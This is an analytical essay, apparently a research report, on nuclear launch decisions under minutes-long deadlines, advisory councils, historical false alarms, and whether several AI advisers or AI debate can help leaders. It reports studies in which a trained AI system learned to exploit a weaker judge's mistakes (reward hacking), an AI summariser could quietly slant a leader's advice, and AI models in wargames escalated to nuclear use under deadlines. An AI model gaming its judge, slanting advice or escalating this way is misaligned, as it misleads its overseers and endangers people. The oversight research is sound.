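Knight-Boyle describes two kinds of meeting, which participants can join by secure phone. In an emergency conference, they work out what is happening. It becomes a nuclear decision conference once the president wants to discuss strike options. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her that more senior people normally join as the warning looks more serious. In a massive surprise attack, however, officers would probably bring in the president at once. With less time, fewer people will have questioned the warning before he hears it.

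Eleven other senior people should also join the call, including the secretaries of defence and state, but Blair notes that they only listen unless the president asks for their views. During exercises, and during real missile launches by North Korea and other countries, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. Blair reports that sometimes none of them joined, which left the president with only the head of Strategic Command. That officer briefs the president on the options and recommends one, so the president then depends on a single source, as he would with a single AI adviser.

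Nobody on the call can veto the president's choice. The secretary of defence can only give advice, although many people believe he has to confirm a launch order. Officers in the Pentagon war room listen to the discussion and start preparing the order while the president is still deciding.

Even advisers who speak up may not slow the president down. Blair argues that officers follow checklists after a warning and that everyone expects the president to order retaliation. Insiders call this pressure "jamming" the president. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, described the system as "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack." If he was right, the conference with advisers has little influence on the decision.

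Chambers and colleagues disagree that launch is the default. They report that conference scripts have become more conversational and that exercises now focus less on an all-out attack. But they also found that most of the president's likely advisers have had little exposure to the process. A secretary of state hearing the terms for the first time is unlikely to challenge a general within seven minutes.

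The president might also bring up using nuclear weapons himself when no missile is on its way. Kehler says officers would then ask why he wanted to use them and bring in other advisers. The law also requires them to refuse an illegal order. With no deadline, they could act as an informal council and delay the decision. Blair doubts they could stop a determined president. The war room normally sends the order straight to the crews, and Strategic Command would almost certainly be too late to cancel it. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, isn't very worried about a president who goes mad in peacetime. He told Knight-Boyle there is much less protection against a president who acts erratically during a war.

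### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning computers displayed a large Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a test scenario into the live system. Senior officers conferred and fighter aircraft took off. Duty officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and ended the alert after about six minutes without consulting President Carter.

On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another alarm, and bomber crews started their engines. The number of missiles on the screens kept changing, and the command posts' displays did not match. The sensors showed nothing, so officers concluded that the warning was false. Carter was not consulted this time either, but he was nearly told of an attack during one of these alarms. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told Blair that he got a call in the middle of the night reporting 220 missiles,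 then another reporting 2,200. He was about to telephone Carter when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false. Blair dates the calls to 1979 but blames a faulty chip. The chip failed in 1980, and the 1979 alarm came in the morning, so 1980 seems more likely.

According to Blair, Brzezinski worried most about how to convince a groggy president that the attack was real and that he had to respond immediately. Brzezinski, the adviser closest to the president, had accepted the warning and was preparing to argue for it. A second adviser on the line might have asked what the radars showed, but might also have helped Brzezinski make his case.

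On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but he reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Several more minutes passed before the lack of any radar detection confirmed that he was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite warnings. Much of this account comes from interviews Petrov gave years later, and he admitted that he had not been certain.

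The alarm of 25 January 1995 is the only one known to have reached a head of state. Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile launched from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the operators had not received the notice. President Boris Yeltsin, his defence minister and the chief of the general staff activated the cases from which they could authorise a nuclear strike, and they conferred by telephone. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that the danger was as great as popular accounts suggest.

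The American officers in 1979 and 1980 caught the errors by comparing different sources of information. Petrov relied mainly on his own judgement, and in 1995 the rocket's path settled the question. No leader's council talked him out of a launch in any of these cases. The current American system makes the comparison of sources a formal step. A warning has to show up on two kinds of sensor that use different physical principles, and human analysts weigh it against the international situation. But in Blair's timeline the radar data arrive only during the president's seven minutes, so a president who decides before then gives up the check that has worked best so far.

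Chambers and colleagues consider a massive launch on a false warning extremely unlikely and worry more about mistakes in the middle of a war. Analysts dismiss a strange signal in peacetime because nobody has a reason to attack, but they would have more reason to believe the same signal during a war. The record of false alarms is also biased, because one that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to write about it.

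Presidents may now hear about ambiguous warnings more often than during the Cold War, because there are more missile launches to assess and the military starts the procedure earlier to gain time. Blair says that, as a result, staff have notified presidents of a possible threat several times. A mistaken missile alert in Hawaii in 2018 came from the state's emergency agency, not the military's sensors. But the agency took 38 minutes to text residents a correction, longer than a missile takes to arrive from Russia.

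### Councils whose consent is required

American officials have tried informally to add a second person to the launch procedure. In 1974 the secretary of defence, James Schlesinger, told officers to check with him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, if President Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a similar instruction at the end of Donald Trump's first term. Neither instruction gave anyone the legal power to stop an order. In *NC3 Decision Making*, the nuclear historian Wellerstein (2019) asks people who rely on an informal veto why they don't want to make it formal. He distinguishes consultation from consent, because a leader can ignore anyone whose agreement he does not need.

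Some other nuclear states seem to require more than one person's consent. In Russia, at least two of the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff must authorise a strike. It isn't publicly known whether the president must be one of them. In France, the president holds half of the codes and a senior military officer on his staff holds the other half. Israel may require both the prime minister and the defence minister to agree. If one person holds both offices, another minister takes the second role.

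In China, such a check exists on paper but has no effect in practice, because the heads of two committees must agree and the same person heads both. Wellerstein warns that secrecy makes all these descriptions uncertain.

An incident in the Cuban missile crisis suggests that a small group can block a nuclear launch very quickly. On 27 October 1962, American ships were dropping small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. According to one officer on board, its exhausted captain wanted to arm a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with the crew, helped calm him. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing and on whose consent he needed. But Arkhipov was already on the submarine, so nobody had to contact him first.

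Americans have proposed several versions of a consent rule.

- In 1975 Jeremy Stone, president of the Federation of American Scientists, suggested that a president should need the approval of a majority of about a dozen congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first.
- A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to approve any first use.
- Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the secretary of defence confirm that an order is valid and the attorney general confirm that it is legal, except when the country is under attack.
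- Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter would require the consent of the next two people in the line of succession. If nobody could reach them in time, the president could decide alone.

The first three apply only to first use or make an exception for an enemy attack, and the fourth falls back on the president when time runs out. None of them guarantees that a second person will consent within the seven minutes. According to Wellerstein, one advantage of such a fallback is that an enemy could not paralyse the country by killing one of the people who have to agree. But somebody then has to decide when to stop trying to reach the others. If the president or his staff make that decision, a captured leader could use the exception to act alone.

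Knight-Boyle is sceptical of two-person control. A secretary of defence is unelected and owes his job to the president, and giving him a veto may be unconstitutional. The second person might also be dead or unreachable, or might disagree, and then the country could not respond. She suggests that sole authority may be the best arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist. Wellerstein thinks it is dangerous to give this power to any one person. Their disagreement depends partly on what happens if the two people fail to agree in time. If submarines survive and the two can keep talking after the attack, the United States loses some of its missiles because of the delay but can still retaliate.

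### How many members to require

Suppose a council has five members, and each can independently be reached in time with probability 0.8. The chance of reaching all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A smaller quorum is much easier to assemble, but it also makes a mistake easier to approve. For the last column below, suppose that all five are on the line and that each would independently approve a given mistaken order with probability 0.3.

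| Members who must consent | Chance of reaching enough of them | Chance that enough of them approve the mistaken order |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 0.2% |
| At least four | 74% | 3% |
| At least three | 94% | 16% |
| At least two | 99% | 47% |

If two members are enough, the leader can go ahead with the two who are most willing, even if the other three object. He may also hear fewer views. A quorum of the defence minister and the chief of staff, for example, includes nobody responsible for diplomacy.

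American missile crews already vote under a rule like the one in the last row. According to Knight-Boyle, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch, even if the other three refuse. The rule works well for making sure that somebody carries out a valid order, but a council meant to restrain a leader needs a higher threshold.

In a real attack, the members' chances of being reached would not be independent, because a single network failure could cut off everybody at once. In the extreme case, either all five are available or none are, and the chance of reaching enough of them is 80% whatever the quorum. A small quorum then offers no advantage in speed and still makes mistakes easier to approve. The members' judgements may not be independent either, for instance if all five rely on the same AI assessment, and then even requiring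 unanimity would do little to prevent mistakes.

Contacting council members also leaves very little time to hear them. If five members share seven minutes equally and the president says nothing, each has 84 seconds to speak.

### Ways to lengthen the window

Chambers and colleagues point out that even perfect sensors would add only seconds or minutes of warning in a large-scale attack, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. They suggest giving priority to preventing false alarms. Earlier warning would be more useful if a missile were aimed at the president, because he might have time to get away.

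The president and his advisers could also make better use of the minutes they have. A visual display could help him understand the situation faster than a voice on the telephone, if the data are reliable and somebody keeps the display simple. Senior advisers could practise in exercises, but they say they don't have time. An adviser who attends only once may also rely too heavily on that one exercise, and leaks about a poor performance could embarrass the government and weaken deterrence.

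Better communications would help a council. If the chance of reaching each of the five members rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of reaching all of them would rise from 33% to 77%. Some of the equipment would be expensive because it has to work during a nuclear war.

Other options would make the decision less urgent. Land-based missiles on mobile launchers would be harder to destroy than missiles in silos, but they would be costly and politically unpopular. Sending more submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert would help more weapons survive an attack. Weaver argues that this would largely remove the need to launch on warning, though Knight-Boyle notes that a rival might see it as preparation for war. Adding conventional weapons that can strike quickly would give the president an alternative to nuclear ones in some situations, but rivals might respond by building more nuclear weapons.

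The political scientist Peter Feaver would rely on missile defence, so that the president could wait while interceptors dealt with the attack. A system that could stop a large Russian attack would be extremely difficult and expensive to build, and Russia could respond by building more missiles.

The most radical option is to give up the ability to launch quickly. Blair would abolish the silo missiles and rely mainly on submarines, which can wait for months. Others would keep the missiles but take them off alert. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail when crews switch them back on, and that in a crisis both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert, with the winner having an incentive to strike first. The second objection does not apply to Blair's plan, which would leave no American silo missiles to put back on alert.

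Chambers and colleagues also want to keep the option of a quick launch. They think it deters Russia, because an attacker can't be sure of destroying the missiles in their silos. Blair thinks the submarines are enough to deter Russia. Neither side can test its claim. Only the options that let a president wait out an attack would allow hours for the decision instead of minutes. The other measures would help a president make better use of the seven minutes but wouldn't add much time.

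### AI in early warning

AI systems could compare sensor data faster than people can. In Blair's timeline, the satellite detects the launch after one minute and the warning teams report after four. An instant assessment would save at most three minutes, giving the president up to ten minutes instead of seven. But the ground radars would not detect the missiles any earlier, so he would spend the extra minutes considering a warning that only the satellites supported.

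AI could help more before a launch. During the Cold War, American analysts knew the routines of the Soviet nuclear forces so well that they could spot unusual behaviour. Chambers and colleagues say that this ability has declined. An AI system could learn a rival's routines and flag departures from them, perhaps days before an attack, so that the leader could gather his council in one place. The system might also treat harmless activity as a warning sign. Chambers and colleagues think such mistakes do limited harm if the warning leads only to planning. They would do more harm if the warning made the leader expect an attack and believe the next alarm more readily.

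If one AI system combined everything, satellites and radar would no longer provide independent checks. A system that misreads a cloud as a launch may interpret an unclear radar signal as confirmation. Analysts could guard against this by keeping the satellite and radar assessments separate until a person compares them. Training the system is also difficult because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from. Developers would have to use simulated attacks, like the one officers had to recognise as false in 1979.

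Petrov also had to reject a warning that the computer had rated highly reliable. An AI system might have reached the right answer if its developers had told it what a real first strike would probably look like. Otherwise it might have made the same error as the computer and explained it more persuasively. Automation bias would then have made it harder for a tired duty officer to disagree.

A more accurate system would still produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of a real attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000, and the system never misses one but gives one false alarm every ten years. Only about 1% of its alarms will be real. If AI reduces false alarms to one every hundred years, about 9% of its alarms will be real, so a leader who launches at every alarm will still usually be wrong. The share of real alarms would be higher during a crisis, but nobody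 knows by how much. A leader who gets that estimate from the same AI system has no independent check on it.

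## Several AI advisers and AI debate under a time limit

Getting advice from several people takes time because a government has to find the advisers, brief them and hear them one after another. AI systems remove most of that delay. Officials can put the same question to five systems at once, and if the systems work independently, the wait is only as long as the slowest one takes to answer. But the leader still has to read a memo from each system, so reading time grows with each added system.

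### What a leader can read in time

Suppose a leader reads 240 words a minute and an AI system takes 30 seconds to write each text. AI debaters took about 30 seconds to reply in a live contest described in *Knowing Ourselves Through Others* (2025).

| What the leader reads | Words | Waiting | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five memos of 400 words | 2,000 | 30 seconds | 8 min 20 s | 8 min 50 s |
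| A debate with two sides, two rounds and 300 words a turn | 1,200 | 30 seconds | 5 min | 5 min 30 s |
| One 300-word summary of the five memos | 300 | 1 minute | 1 min 15 s | 2 min 15 s |

In the debate, both sides write at the same time, and the leader reads the first round while they write the second. The summary takes an extra 30 seconds because the summariser has to wait for the memos.

Reading time is a serious limit only when a leader has just minutes to decide. A president with the seven minutes of Blair's timeline could finish the debate and have a minute and a half left to decide, but he could not finish the memos. With four minutes, as in the earlier example of an unidentified aircraft, he could finish only the summary. With seven hours, as with the suspicious ship, he could read everything several times.

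Reading faster would not help much. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) excluded participants who read a debate at more than 400 words a minute. Even at that speed, the leader would need five minutes to read the five memos, and he would still have to think about them. Five aides could each read one memo in 1 minute 40 seconds, but then they would have to tell him what they had read. If one of them combined the five reports, he would be getting a summary again.

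### Whoever writes the summary becomes the only adviser

When a leader has less time to decide, the case for a summary is stronger and its writer has more power. A summariser can leave out an option or turn two sharp objections into one mild sentence. The leader has nothing to compare the summary with, so he can't tell what is missing. If the same AI system summarises the other advisers' memos every morning, a small but steady slant could also change his goals over time, even if five independent systems wrote those memos.

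The simplest remedy is to drop the summariser and have each of the five systems write its own 60-word summary. The leader could read all five in the same 1 minute 15 seconds. Sixty words are enough for a recommendation, the main reason for it and perhaps one warning. The leader would have to compare the five summaries himself, but nobody could remove a dissenting view before it reached him.

A leader could also read only the points on which the advisers disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which two AI advisers look for the premise or step on which the rest of their dispute depends. After each exchange, an adviser can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The test used 620 expert-level exam questions on which the advisers initially disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were weaker AI models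 that got only about 20% of the questions right on their own. They got 62.1% right after this procedure, 57.0% after reading two separate opinions, and 49.2% after an ordinary debate in which neither side could change its answer.

But the advisers ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and the judges accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. Since the judges were wrong on nearly four questions in ten, most of their mistakes must have come after both advisers had agreed on the wrong answer. A leader who saw only the remaining disagreements would usually have seen none. He would be better protected if he also saw what the advisers first disagreed about, which of them changed its answer, and why.

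The result also depended on the advisers and the judges. Judges did slightly better with two separate opinions than with the procedure when one of the two pairs of advisers was used. Stronger judges did slightly better with ordinary debate. Jiang and colleagues used no human judges, so it is unclear which of these patterns would hold for a head of government. A judge who always followed the better adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, more often than with any of the procedures. But a leader usually doesn't know in advance which adviser is better.

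Forcing AI systems to agree can make them less accurate. In one experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), panels of three copies of the same AI model read a debate and then had to reach a consensus. Their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Panel members in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. George warned about unanimous recommendations of this kind.

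Another remedy is to have someone challenge the summary. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggest that one side summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, until the dispute comes down to a single consideration. They think this works well when the considerations can simply be added together, but are unsure whether it works in general. A 300-word summary with a 100-word challenge would take 1 minute 40 seconds to read. However, the challenger must have read the original memos, and it will miss an omission if it shares the summariser's slant.

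### Why five advisers may count as fewer than two

Several opinions are more reliable than one because separate mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes that all the advisers share do not. Suppose that n advisers are equally accurate, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. Averaging their opinions is then as good as averaging the opinions of this many independent advisers:

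n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of the average error. If each adviser's error has variance σ², the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. A correlation of r between the errors multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r, which is equivalent to dividing the number of advisers by that factor. With five advisers and r = 0.6, the factor is 3.4, so the five are equivalent to about 1.5 independent advisers.

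| Correlation of errors | 2 advisers count as | 5 count as | 20 count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

However many advisers a leader consults, together they count as at most 1/r independent advisers, where r is the correlation between their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, describes the same kind of limit on how much independent evidence extra judges can add when their errors are positively correlated. Two advisers with a correlation of 0.2 count for as much as an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.6. This matters when time is short, because a leader could read the two advisers' memos in 3 minutes 20 seconds.

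Measurements suggest that language models' errors are closely correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. This is a rate of agreement, so it can't serve as r in the formula. But Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants fitted job descriptions, and the errors in those ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

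Forecasting is closer to what a leader needs in a crisis. Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) put 568 resolved questions from a forecasting website to three models from different companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This overstates how much the models' flaws overlap. Two forecasters who both give an event a reasonable 60% chance will both be off by 60 points if it does not happen, even if neither made a mistake. But all three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. If they do the same with questions about war, a leader who asks all three whether his rival will attack might take three inflated estimates as confirmation that an attack is likely.

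*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 small models on estimation questions, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. In one comparison, averaging all 15 models did not reduce the bias, though it would have cut the bias to about a quarter of its size if the models' biases had been independent. Asking the same model many times removed its random variation but left its typical error on each question.

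*Hidden Clones* (2026) reports correlations among 17 models that interpret images: 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 across families. Using a different calculation from the formula above, it concludes that together the models were worth fewer than three independent voters.

| Task | Correlation of errors | Five such advisers count as |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 |
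| Rating job applicants (Kim and colleagues) | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| Estimation, less sensitive methods (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.64 to 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Questions about images, different families (*Hidden Clones*) | 0.53 | 1.6 |

The last column applies the formula to each correlation. None of these tasks is a military crisis, and many of the models are small or old. Newer models are not necessarily more independent, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even across different companies and designs. A government that bought the best system from each of five companies might therefore get five advisers that usually fail together. It isn't clear how much buying from different companies helps. Using models from different companies lowered the correlation somewhat in the image test, but among the small models,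 those from the same family were not clearly more alike than those from different families.

A majority vote among AI advisers can be less accurate than the best single adviser. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. A leader with such a panel would almost always have received the right advice from at least one model, but might have dismissed it because most of the others disagreed.

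Correlated errors affect other kinds of forecasting too. The US government's COVID-19 forecast, which combined models from many research teams, improved on a simple baseline by 34%. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), the improvement would have been 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated.

Human forecasters on a crowd platform make more independent errors. Spiro cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, which would make five people count as 2.3 to 3.6 independent forecasters. Ministers who have worked together for years and read the same intelligence are probably less independent than strangers on a website. A government could make its AI advisers more independent by giving them different information. If one saw only sensor data and another only diplomatic reports, they could not both repeat an error from the same document, though they might still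 share habits from their training.

### How AI debate is meant to work

If only one of five AI advisers is right, the leader needs a way to find out which one. Debate might provide it, because the lone adviser gets a chance to show where the other four went wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check.

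1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Suppose one system says that an approaching aircraft is hostile because it is not transmitting its identity. The other replies that the crew reported a broken transmitter an hour ago. The first then has to show that the report was false or give up the point. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument to a statement he can check, and can do so without knowing everything about the aircraft.

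A debate can be short because it leaves out all the arguments that neither side needs. In the simplest case, one side makes a statement x about a question q, the other makes a reply y, and the judge H decides. The first side can force a win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

There is a statement that still convinces the judge whatever the reply. Each further round adds another step of this kind. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play and enough rounds, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to achieve it.

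Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, could see only six pixels of each image. It identified the digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these tests the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance, and it did much better in tests where it could change its answer. A debate for a leader should therefore make each side state its recommendation before the arguments begin.

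Later theory reduced the work required of the debaters and the judge. The original proof assumed that the honest side could carry out enormous calculations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent with far more computing power.

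Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, then asked how little of a debate the judge has to read. One side writes out every step of a calculation, and the other points to a single step that it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a calculation of s elementary operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations. This would be ideal for a leader with four minutes to decide, but it requires a dispute that comes down to one step with a definite right answer, and disputes over whether a rival is bluffing rarely do.

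### What people and AI judges learned from debates

Experiments on AI debate before 2025 gave mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but it often did no better than letting the judge answer alone when both had the same information. A leader in a crisis may be closer to the first case, because his advisers have read files that he has no time to read.

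The experiment by Carro and colleagues is the most relevant recent one because it had human judges and compared debate with a single adviser. It involved 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The single adviser argued for one of the two statements and answered the judge's questions, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

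These results favour debate, but they do not show that it makes people reliable judges. After a debate, the judges still chose the wrong one of two statements about 42% of the time. The groups were small, and final accuracy was only 9 percentage points higher after debate than after a single adviser. The single adviser also argued for the false statement half the time. A real adviser would presumably be right more often, which would make debate's advantage smaller.

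Several judges did better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of small groups by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Other participants discussed the debate with each other for 3 to 10 minutes, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. For a council with little time, this suggests that members should read the same debate separately and vote at once. Five members reading at the same time take no longer than one if they read at the same speed. However, the votes came from a reanalysis of individual answers, and no actual council faced the consequences of a decision.

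Style can also sway a judge. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit common biases, without changing the evidence in the story. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. They used only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one AI model, so typical manipulative writing might have less effect. The result still weakens the hope that an opponent will expose every trick, because the rewrites swayed people even though each debate included an opponent.

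Governments might want an AI judge instead, because it can read a debate almost instantly. Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit. When the models were not told what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Discussion after the debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but did not help panels made up of seven copies of one model. On these uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

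Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. One AI system proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise the objections as opinions instead of checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a leader who notes that "one adviser has concerns" without checking those concerns would be making the same mistake.

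### Limits on words, rounds and time

Researchers have tested short debates, though usually for reasons other than a crisis. A debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment was 600 words long, which a person reading 240 words a minute could finish in two and a half minutes. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and saw no measurable change in the judge's performance, so one objection provided most of the benefit. If this also holds for human judges, a leader could read a 200-word recommendation and a 100-word objection in 1 minute 15 seconds, the same time as the 300-word summary, and would see an argument against the recommendation that a summary might have left out.

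Word limits can also make a debate fairer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI system to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with a weaker AI model as judge. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also kept the critic from giving some clear explanations that might have helped the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, an extra round of debate made up for it. In a crisis, the leader who most needs an extra round may not have time to read it.

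*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes software that keeps AI speeches within the time limits of competitive debating by estimating how long each speech takes to say aloud. In a live contest with 30-second replies, each debate lasted about 20 minutes. Three people picked the winner based on technical completion, consistent argument and entertainment value, so the contest did not measure accuracy.

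Neither clock applied to the judge's decision. A search found no experiment that gave the judge of an AI debate a deadline. Liu and colleagues instead made participants wait a minimum time before moving on to the next turn. The accuracy figures for human judges therefore come from people who could take their time. Some evidence suggests that a deadline would matter. Irving and colleagues cite two studies in which time pressure influenced people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believed its conclusion, and one study that found no such influence. Nobody knows how much lower accuracy would be for a leader with four minutes to decide.

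Developers could also use debate before a crisis, to train the system. In the original proposal, people judge debates during training, and the trained system can then answer without a debate, so the leader has nothing extra to read. Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence that such training works. A system trained without a critic learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The system's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. But a leader who consults a system trained this way in a crisis still relies on a single adviser and has to trust that its training covered similar questions.

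### Questions without a known answer

All these accuracy figures come from questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Some crisis questions also have factual answers, such as whether an aircraft is hostile or whether a rival is about to attack. But a leader also has to decide how many lives an island is worth, or whether to accept a humiliating settlement. These questions have no answer key, and preference capture would affect his judgement most on them.

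Irving and colleagues admitted that someone could accept that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They asked whether debate could move people away from moral views that were wrong from the start. Kenton and colleagues listed value judgements among the tasks for which people most need methods like debate, but they chose mathematics because they could check the answers.

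Researchers have struggled to say which verdicts were right in debates on open questions. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes a jury of AI models that was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. Nobody could check the verdicts without a known answer, so the paper does not base its main findings on them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) covers debates on subjective questions before an AI judge. Its design could not measure the judge's accuracy, but the judge's prior beliefs had a significant influence.

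In that paper, AI systems were also more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If a government assigns two copies of one model to debate a blockade and the model favours it, the case against the blockade gets the weaker advocate. Multiple advocacy has the same problem when one department has fewer resources than another. Swapping the sides and running the debate again would not help, because whichever copy argues against the blockade would still be the weaker one. A different model that opposes the blockade might argue better, for the same reason that a sincere dissenter is more useful than a devil's advocate.

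Carro and colleagues showed that debate can correct some beliefs people already held, but those beliefs concerned subjects few people care deeply about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The prime minister in the border dispute has come to see himself as a man who does not yield. Two AI debaters could convince him that the neighbour's offer is genuine and would give him everything he wanted when he took office. They could also debate whether he should still want it, but he would judge that debate himself.

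## How deadlines change AI advice and leaders' reliance on it

A deadline can distort a decision by changing what an AI system recommends or how carefully the leader checks the recommendation. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately. The evidence on AI systems comes from simulations without a human leader, and most of the evidence on people comes from volunteers doing simple tasks.

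### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. He ran 21 games, including three in which a model played against itself. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won.

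In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the other side's move, announced an intention, then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, which Payne scored on a scale the models could not see. The scores included −95 for complete surrender, 175 for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, 450 for using one, 850 for threatening the enemy's cities and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

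GPT-5.2 changed most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. The median of its highest score per game rose from 175 to 900. The share of games in which it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold, a score of 450 or more, rose from 17% to 100%.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
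| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

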